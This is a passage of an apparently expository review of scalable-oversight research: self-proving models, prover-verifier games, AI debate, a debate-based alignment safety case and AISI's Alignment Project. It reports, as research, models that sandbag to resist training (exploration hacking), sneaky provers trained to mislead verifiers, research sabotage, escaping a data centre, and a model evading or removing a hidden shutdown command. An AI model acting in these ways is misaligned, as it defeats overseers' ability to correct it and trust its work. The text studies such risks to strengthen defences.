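The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides the left-hand side, so none is larger than 53. A model that outputs 1 as the answer can't produce a proof, because every such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

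Amit and colleagues call a model *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answer and proof with probability at least β, for inputs drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model's answers are right with probability at least β − s. In the divisor task, s is zero. The bound s holds for every input and every prover, while β is an average for one model over one input distribution.

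A small language model with 6.3 million parameters was trained in several ways. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples of valid proofs. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, so it followed transcript learning. Another variant added intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm to the example proofs.

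| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, 38.5% of the model's answers were correct but came without a valid proof, so a user who insisted on proofs would have had to throw them away. Verifier feedback recovered about half of these, but the run took more than a month on one graphics processor. Training on intermediate steps worked better and took far less time. The model also proved answers that needed more steps than its examples had shown, so it hadn't just learned to copy Euclid's algorithm for a fixed number of steps.

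This is a very easy case for a proof system, because the proof is a single message and the verifier could run Euclid's algorithm itself. For harder problems, the developer needs a source of example proofs. Doubly-efficient proofs are one source, because their honest prover is a program that the developer can feasibly run. Another is to choose a solution first and build a problem around it, but a model trained on such problems may learn how people construct them instead of how to solve them. Long proofs are also harder to learn. Amit and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for transcript learning grows no faster than the square of the proof's length, under the simplifying assumption of convexity, which neural networks don't generally satisfy.

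They consider reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a popular training method, to be an implementation of their second method. How much this training guarantees depends on what the verifier checks. A verifier that runs ten tests on a program is sound for the claim that the program passes those tests, but not for the claim that the program is correct.

### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks nobody can write a sound verifier by hand, so researchers have tried to train one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that is correct. They ask when the game's stable outcomes are proof systems with both completeness and soundness.

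The answer depends on who commits to a strategy first:

- If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because anything informative would help the verifier reject false claims.
- If both commit at once, a sound proof system is stable, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound proof systems.

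The last case resembles an ordinary interactive proof, where the verifier's procedure is public and the prover can look for weaknesses in it. Training for this case takes a lot of computation, because each change to the verifier must account for how the prover would respond. Anil and colleagues instead aimed for the second case by training the two networks in alternation, then checked whether the result was sound.

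In their main experiment, an image of 10 by 10 red and blue squares contains one plus sign, and the prover always argues that the plus is a particular colour. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so the prover has to tell it where to look. During training, the prover learned to send the location of the plus when its claim was true. When the claim was false, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

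High accuracy during training is weak evidence of soundness, because the verifier may only have learned to recognise some habit of the prover it trained with. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier, then trained the prover further against it and used an optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. The verifier resisted both attacks almost perfectly, but one they had trained alongside a cooperative prover accepted every false claim. They add that the first verifier may still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

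### Proofs that people can read

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played the game with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check.

One experiment began by training a model only to get the right answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

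Their alternative uses a verifier much smaller than the prover and repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. Half the time it plays a "helpful" role and has to give a correct solution. The other half it plays a "sneaky" role and has to give an incorrect one.

The helpful solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors got better and faster at judging them. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions went from obvious to subtle, and the contractors found them harder to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

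To test soundness, they trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three different reward schemes. These attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by training compute). Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

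The size of the verifier mattered in a way that the theorems don't predict. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust when the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause. In an interactive proof, a prover gains nothing from predicting everything about the verifier except its coin tosses, but a prover can exploit the mistakes of a trained verifier.

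Training the prover to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. To reduce this loss, they train one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiments with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the rewritten solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained with the original game 22.3%. But they ran no tests with people, so it is unclear how much easier the rewritten solutions are to check. They also note that their version of the original game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may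 account for some of the difference.

Both experiments need known correct answers for training. The verifier can help with problems that nobody can grade only if what it learned in training carries over to them, and neither experiment tested whether it does.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games above, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. This corresponds to NP. Interactive proofs reach PSPACE because the verifier can also ask questions and make random choices. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore has trained networks exchange several messages, with one prover or with two that can't communicate with each other. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the sound and complete protocols are again the stable outcomes when the verifier commits first, provided that the players are scored on their *worst* input. Training normally minimises the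 average error, which can be tiny even if the verifier always fails on some inputs.

Hammond and Adam-Day first trained a verifier to tell whether two graphs of about ten vertices each are isomorphic. They limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't solve the problem alone. With one prover and several messages, the verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. Its accuracy didn't improve with a single message, with debate or with two provers. The verifier may have learned a simple strategy in which it picks a vertex in one graph and asks the prover for the matching vertex in the other, which could explain the difference. This strategy requires the verifier to ask questions, and Hammond and Adam-Day think it is harder to learn with two provers.

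Their second task was to check whether a Python program does what its description asks. They took correct solutions to coding problems and used a model to add subtle bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini was the verifier. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The question-and-answer protocols, with either one or two provers, did best, with a gain of around 11%.

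Some of that advantage came from how they had trained the lone verifier. It at first rejected too many programs, and training it only on the cases it had judged correctly made this worse. When they sometimes replaced its verdict with the right one during training, its accuracy rose considerably. The same change had mixed effects on the accuracy of the other protocols, though it improved all of them on the hardest cases.

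To measure those cases, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each protocol ten times on every test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. This is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, but all ten runs used the same trained prover. They write that their methods shouldn't be understood as guaranteeing safety, and that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it might later use on people.

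### Every prover, or every prover tried so far

The soundness proofs for the graph protocol and the divisor task hold for any prover, including ones that nobody has built yet.

An experiment can only test particular provers. If one prover makes 10,000 attempts to pass off a false claim and none succeeds, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.03%. That bound doesn't apply to a different prover, or to the same prover after more training.

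For example, suppose a trained verifier accepts any argument containing a certain string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so random attempts won't find the right one. Training a prover won't find it either if strings that are nearly right earn no extra reward. The verifier would pass every test described above, but a more capable prover that could study the verifier's weights might work out the string. Kirchner and colleagues concede that their attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one family of models.

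In theory, repetition makes up for a verifier's occasional errors, but only if the rounds are independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that Zhang and Sedoc assumed both independent rounds and an idealised verifier in their earlier analysis of conversations between people and language models as interactive proofs.

Rounds are not automatically independent when the verifier is a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a protocol in which a verifier questions a prover for several rounds, and the error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In the graph protocol, such a bound holds because the verifier tosses a new coin in every round. But a language model that doesn't know enough chemistry to see an error in round one will probably miss it in round ten as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's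 decisions to accept or reject were little better than chance. The paper's explanation is that the verifier lacked the knowledge to judge even single steps.

### Debates between language models

Debate is supposed to need less from the judge, because an opponent points out which step to check. Early experiments compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. If the theory is right, judges should do better with debate than with consultancy, and better still as the debaters improve.

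Kirchner and colleagues list an early study, from 2022, in which Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people didn't make human judges more accurate when time was short. But in 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues optimised language models to be persuasive, without using correct answers, and found that their debates helped both human judges and weaker models. Most of this work used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. As with the handwritten digits, the debaters had more information than the judge but not necessarily more ability, and they could settle many points by quoting the text.

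Debate might also beat consultancy only by doing less harm, because an adviser who argues for wrong answers can leave a judge worse off than having no help at all. Hammond and Adam-Day report that when Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, debate again beat consultancy but was only a little better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this was because they hadn't trained their models to debate. Later that year, Arnesen and colleagues did train theirs, and judges became more accurate in debates but not in consultancies. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because it suggests that practice at winning makes a model more helpful to the judge only if the model has an opponent, but it covers only questions about reading passages.

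In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseen model and its overseer grows, using four games that included debate and a search for backdoors in code. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen model became stronger. The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE doesn't capture this decline because it assumes a judge that never makes a mistake on the final step.

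*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies debate for its original purpose, as a source of training rewards. A weak judge grades a stronger model's answer after seeing only the answer, after a consultancy, or after a debate with a critic. The paper found that debate helped the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found less uniform results. The experiment used ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge, and recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand so that those who already knew the answer would not look like successes for debate. People became more accurate after debates, but their accuracy did not really change after consultancies (51.25% before, 48.75% after).

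AI judges mostly didn't benefit. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither change is strong evidence on its own, because the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 4.4% for GPT-5.2 and 6.8% for Claude, and these were two of several comparisons. But a developer who wants to replace human judges with cheaper models, as most plans for training with debate require, can't assume that results with human judges will carry over to models.

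Judges may decide more accurately when the two models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, try to resolve their disagreement together before a weaker judge decides. This beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Cooperation makes sense if both models are trying to find the right answer. But theorists gave debaters opposing goals in case one tries to deceive the judge, and two cooperating models could agree on a falsehood that neither has a reason to expose. To find out which arrangement is safer, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with models trained to mislead the judge, like Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers.

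## From correct answers to safe behaviour

The theorems about debate apply when the debaters play as well as they can and people judge the last step correctly. A developer who used debate to train a model would still have to show that the model plays that well, that people judge well enough, and that the model keeps giving true answers once it is in use. Even then, true answers might not be enough to prevent harm.

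In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what such a developer would have to argue. A *safety case* is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy advises the company's researchers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, on questions that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is sabotage, such as faked data or false results in the paper the model sends back.

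The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small while the model is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The theorems about equilibria in prover-estimator debate support part of claim 2. Everything else needs other evidence, and Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

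### Models that hold back in training

Claim 1 requires training to reach an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. Training might get stuck before then, as it seems to have done with the small models in Guan and Hou's experiment. Buhl and colleagues worry more about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

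Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose one of Alice's false claims, but never raises it. Reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that a model tries, so Bob is never rewarded for the objection and Alice keeps winning. The scores then level off, as they would at a real equilibrium.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that a model can resist training in this way. The researchers taught models to underperform on chosen tasks, and reinforcement learning then failed to restore the hidden ability, although the models still did well on related tasks. Monitoring could detect these models, and training them on examples of good work quickly restored the ability. But because the researchers built in the behaviour deliberately, the results don't show how often it would arise unprompted or how easy a subtler version would be to detect.

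As a remedy, Buhl and colleagues want an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. A developer could freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, it probably didn't depend on Bob holding back. However, if Bob is a copy of the same model, he may hold back in the extra training too. The developer could also sample many attempts from a weaker, trusted model and treat the best as a minimum that the stronger model should reach. This can't reveal an objection that only the stronger model can find.

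Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. Buhl and colleagues still prefer this problem to detecting whether a model is scheming, because "could this model be earning more reward?" has a fairly precise meaning, unlike "is it scheming?"

### When people are wrong

Claim 2 compares the debate with M, a computation far too large to run. M covers every possible argument and counterargument, and a person judges the end of every branch. A good protocol gets the same result by following a single branch.

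The theorems treat the person as an oracle whose answers count as the truth. If people misjudge some kinds of question, M gives the wrong answer and a perfect debate reproduces it. Random errors should average out over many rounds of training, but a bias that most people share won't. M can also give the wrong answer even when every person judges correctly. Alice might switch between two meanings of a term, as in the iceberg puzzle, and someone who sees only the end of one branch won't notice. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

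Past experiments may make human judges look better than they are. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't. This probably contributed to the success, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from AISI, proposes a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, gets an extra power:

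1. Bob fixes a rule that says which questions he rejects. The rule may reject at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. If the debate uses a person's answer to a rejected question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.
3. All other answers stand.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument would survive any set of errors up to size ε. Suppose she claims that most of 30,000 survey replies favour a proposal, and 18,000 do. If ε is 1% of the replies, Bob can overturn 300, which still leaves a clear majority in favour. But if she claims that all 30,000 answers about a contract are favourable, Bob only has to overturn one, so the protocol would reject every contract, including good ones.

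Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so it is too long to write down. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The judge restores Cliff each time and asks whether he rejects a particular question. The judge also tries him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. This keeps the rule fixed, but Cliff has to work out a lot in advance, which could be very hard.

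The error rate ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the kind they get wrong. The developer could instead record the questions that debates reach and measure errors over those. But those questions may be strange, so there is less reason to expect people to answer nearly all of them correctly.

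One reader asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when nobody knows the right answers. Someone replied that larger and more expert teams could judge some of the questions again, or that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second method would set ε near the highest value that still allows useful work, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

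Another reader pointed out that if the debate is about a single program, Bob can reject every question about it, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. The same could happen in a debate about whether one AI system is safe.

### Errors after training

A model can answer well in training and badly afterwards. Aaronson argues that alignment can be seen as a problem of how models generalise to situations unlike those in training. Any model that a reputable company releases will have answered in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. The important question is whether it will still act that way in new situations.

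For claim 3, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model while it is in use. The developers use debates to assess every answer and action, and retrain the model at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. If the model starts to behave worse, it loses reward. This corrects mistakes only after they happen, so the method needs a setting in which a few mistakes do little harm.

Christiano had described such *low-stakes* settings in 2021. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. If the rewards were always right, total losses compared with an aligned system would grow no faster than ρk√T. If the model still gets a fraction ε′ of its decisions wrong after training, the bound becomes

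ρk√T + ρε′T

leaving out constants. With an update every ten decisions and an error rate of 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. From then on the errors that training can't remove dominate, however often the developers retrain the model.

Claim 4 is that these errors can't add up to something unacceptable. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a 12-hour run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. An average run will then have ten bad actions. If they occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But a misaligned model could take no bad actions in two runs out of three and 30 in the third, and its average would still be 1%. The developer therefore needs to limit the number of bad actions in each run as well as the average.

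Resetting the data centre stops one run from leaving notes for the next, but copies of the same model could still reach the same conclusion about when to act. As a further check, the developers would train a version of the model to assess the finished paper, and would use the paper only if it passed several debates in a row. But if the judges share a blind spot, a paper that passes one debate will probably pass all of them.

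### A single catastrophic act

If a single action could cause a catastrophe, retraining the model afterwards is no help, and an error rate of one in a million may still be too high. To be 95% confident that the rate is even that low, a developer would need to run about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations in which the model might do harm.

A stronger theorem doesn't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues' protocol is sound for every question, but the trained model only approximates the strategy in the theorem and may depart from it on the question that matters.

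Buhl and colleagues have two hopes for high-stakes settings, though they say they are far from confident in either. Developers could have the model propose many possible actions, then hold debates to choose among them before it carries any out. Or the tools used to detect exploration hacking might also find situations in which a model would behave badly, so that developers could include them in training. They also suggest postponing the problem by using early systems, in careful low-stakes conditions, for the research that later systems will need.

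### True answers and good actions

In this safety case, honesty means giving correct answers. An agent can meet that standard and still do harm. For example, it could write a paper in which every sentence is true but leave out the experiments that count against its conclusion.

A model could also exploit its freedom to choose. Suppose 1,000 designs for a piece of software meet the specification equally well, and one has a weakness the model could use later. If the model picks that design, a debate about whether it meets the specification will correctly end in "yes". AISI calls this the *exploitable search* problem, and wants methods that force a model to choose at random between equally good solutions.

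One idea is to accept only solutions whose text has a certain hash value. This would rule out most solutions, but a model could reword any design until its text qualified. If one text in 1,000 qualifies, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The restriction would have to depend on the design rather than its wording, and nobody has shown how to do that.

Debating each action, with a question like "is this the right next step?", would cover more. But people would also have to judge what is right. Buhl and colleagues restricted their case to research questions without value judgements because they expect people to be less biased about such questions. They leave open how far honest answers lead to good actions.

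*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case is a tool for finding and reducing hazards throughout a system's life, whereas work on AI has tended to justify a system after it is built. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it specifies the training method and the data centre as well as the final argument. But it lists three threats from the agent (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) and works through only one.

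### How much communication agreement takes

Debate settles one question at a time. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses complexity theory to study how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree about what they are trying to achieve. In the paper's basic model, everyone is honest and reasons perfectly.

There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. Agents have different information about the true state and may start with different *priors*, the probabilities they assign before learning anything. They exchange messages and update the score they expect on each objective. They agree once any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective, except with a small probability δ.

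For example, suppose a task is acceptable only if it is both legal and safe. A person knows it is legal, a robot knows it is safe, and each gives the other condition a 50% chance. The person announces an expected score of 0.5. She would have announced 0 if the task were illegal, so the robot infers that the task is legal and announces 1. She now knows the task is safe, and they agree.

Nayebi's main theorem says that, for some objectives and priors, every possible protocol needs at least

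Ω(MN² log(1/ε))

bits of communication, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound. Doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree. Unlimited computing power doesn't help.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people should settle on a small set of objectives. The formula supports this conclusion only if the number of values is enormous. With 100 agents, 10,000 objectives and an ε of 1%, it gives about 660 million bits before the constant, or 83 megabytes, which is roughly a long novel from each agent. The total becomes hopelessly large if people need a separate objective for each of 2¹⁰⁰ situations, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they do. Although it assumes ideal agents, it is also a worst-case result about objectives. If many of our values are related,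 agreeing on some of them may settle much of the rest.

Nayebi's other bounds depend on D, the number of possible states. For a natural class of protocols in which agents first establish a common prior and no message changes their beliefs too abruptly, the bound rises to

Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)])

where ν measures how far apart the priors are at the start. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so this can be far more than anyone could communicate. Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement, with a number of messages that grows in proportion to D, so the dependence on D is about right for this class.

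Agents with limited computing power may have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' priors differ by one part in a million, they may need about a million samples to detect the difference. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, where a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough task. But the theorem covers only protocols that rely on random samples, whereas a debater who knows about a rare hazard can point to it straight away.

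Nayebi similarly advises overseers to search for the situations that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover everything evenly. Nayebi suggests *corrigibility* (an AI system letting people correct it and switch it off) as a small set of objectives that many people might accept.

However, an AI system that agrees perfectly with people will also share their systematic mistakes.

### What the Alignment Project asks for

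AISI's Alignment Project pays researchers to work on problems like these. According to AISI, it received over 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round. It chose 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards in February 2026 and reported a total fund of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

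Complexity theory has its own section in the project's research agenda. Several of the problems would repair gaps in the debate safety case:

- **Better debates.** Bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate without letting obfuscated arguments win. Find a protocol that prevents exploration hacking, perhaps by letting debaters improve on answers that are correct but incomplete.
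- **Human error.** Let the estimator block questions that exploit people's biases.
- **Honesty without correctness.** When nobody can find the right answer, guarantee that the debate at least returns the model's real best guess.
- **Independent evidence.** Determine when several pieces of evidence really are independent and when they share a hidden source.
- **Backdoors.** Find out when it is possible to defend against a model that behaves well until it meets a secret trigger.

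Part of the list is already out of date. For example, one question on it is whether there is a better definition of stability than the one in the 2025 preprint, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.

Backdoors could also be useful to developers. Aaronson imagines hiding a shutdown command in a model so well that even the model can't find it. But the model might disable the command without finding it, by running inside a program that overwrites anything resembling an order to shut down. It could also train a successor that lacks the command. Aaronson therefore asks what it would mean for a backdoor to be unremovable, or removable only through sacrifices that the model wouldn't want to make.

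AISI's case for the programme is that high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as experiments. Theory can show when a protocol rewards the right behaviour, how large its errors can be, and when no protocol could work. The history of debate gives this some support. Theorists found the mistake in the definition of stability on paper, before any developer had relied on it. Later researchers also knew they needed an extra assumption, from the proof that no single-prover method covers every computation. Buhl and colleagues add that if AI systems end up doing most alignment research, people will need to understand the subject well to evaluate their work.

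### The case that the hard part lies elsewhere

Some of the strongest doubts come from inside the programme. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing alignment research over to AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. Three of its co-authors, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, also worked on the debate safety case.

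Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the model they care about. Experts disagree about such judgments, and there is no known answer to check them against. Debate can break the question into smaller ones, but some of those will need the same kind of judgment. Breaking it up helps only if people judge the smaller questions more reliably, and Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody knows how often they do.

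Training makes this worse if it rewards research that human reviewers approve of, because the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a scheming model has a 50% chance of looking safe in each of ten experiments. If the experiments are independent, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking safe in all ten. But suppose they all depend on one assumption about how models behave, and a scheming model would look safe in every experiment if that assumption were wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, the model has about a 10% chance of looking safe in all ten. Someone who treated the experiments as independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 100, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

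Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols do not solve this satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob say that several subclaims may fail together, but only if he already suspects the connection. The debate also needs a rule for turning the subclaims into a conclusion, and nobody has one for deciding whether a model is safe.

They suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check, and scoring it by how well another system can predict the original findings from those results. Fewer results would mean fewer hidden connections to miss. They also propose testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't, and on finished research projects that are too recent for the models to know about. In both cases, researchers could compare the judges' verdict with a known answer, which they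 won't have when judging whether a new model is safe.
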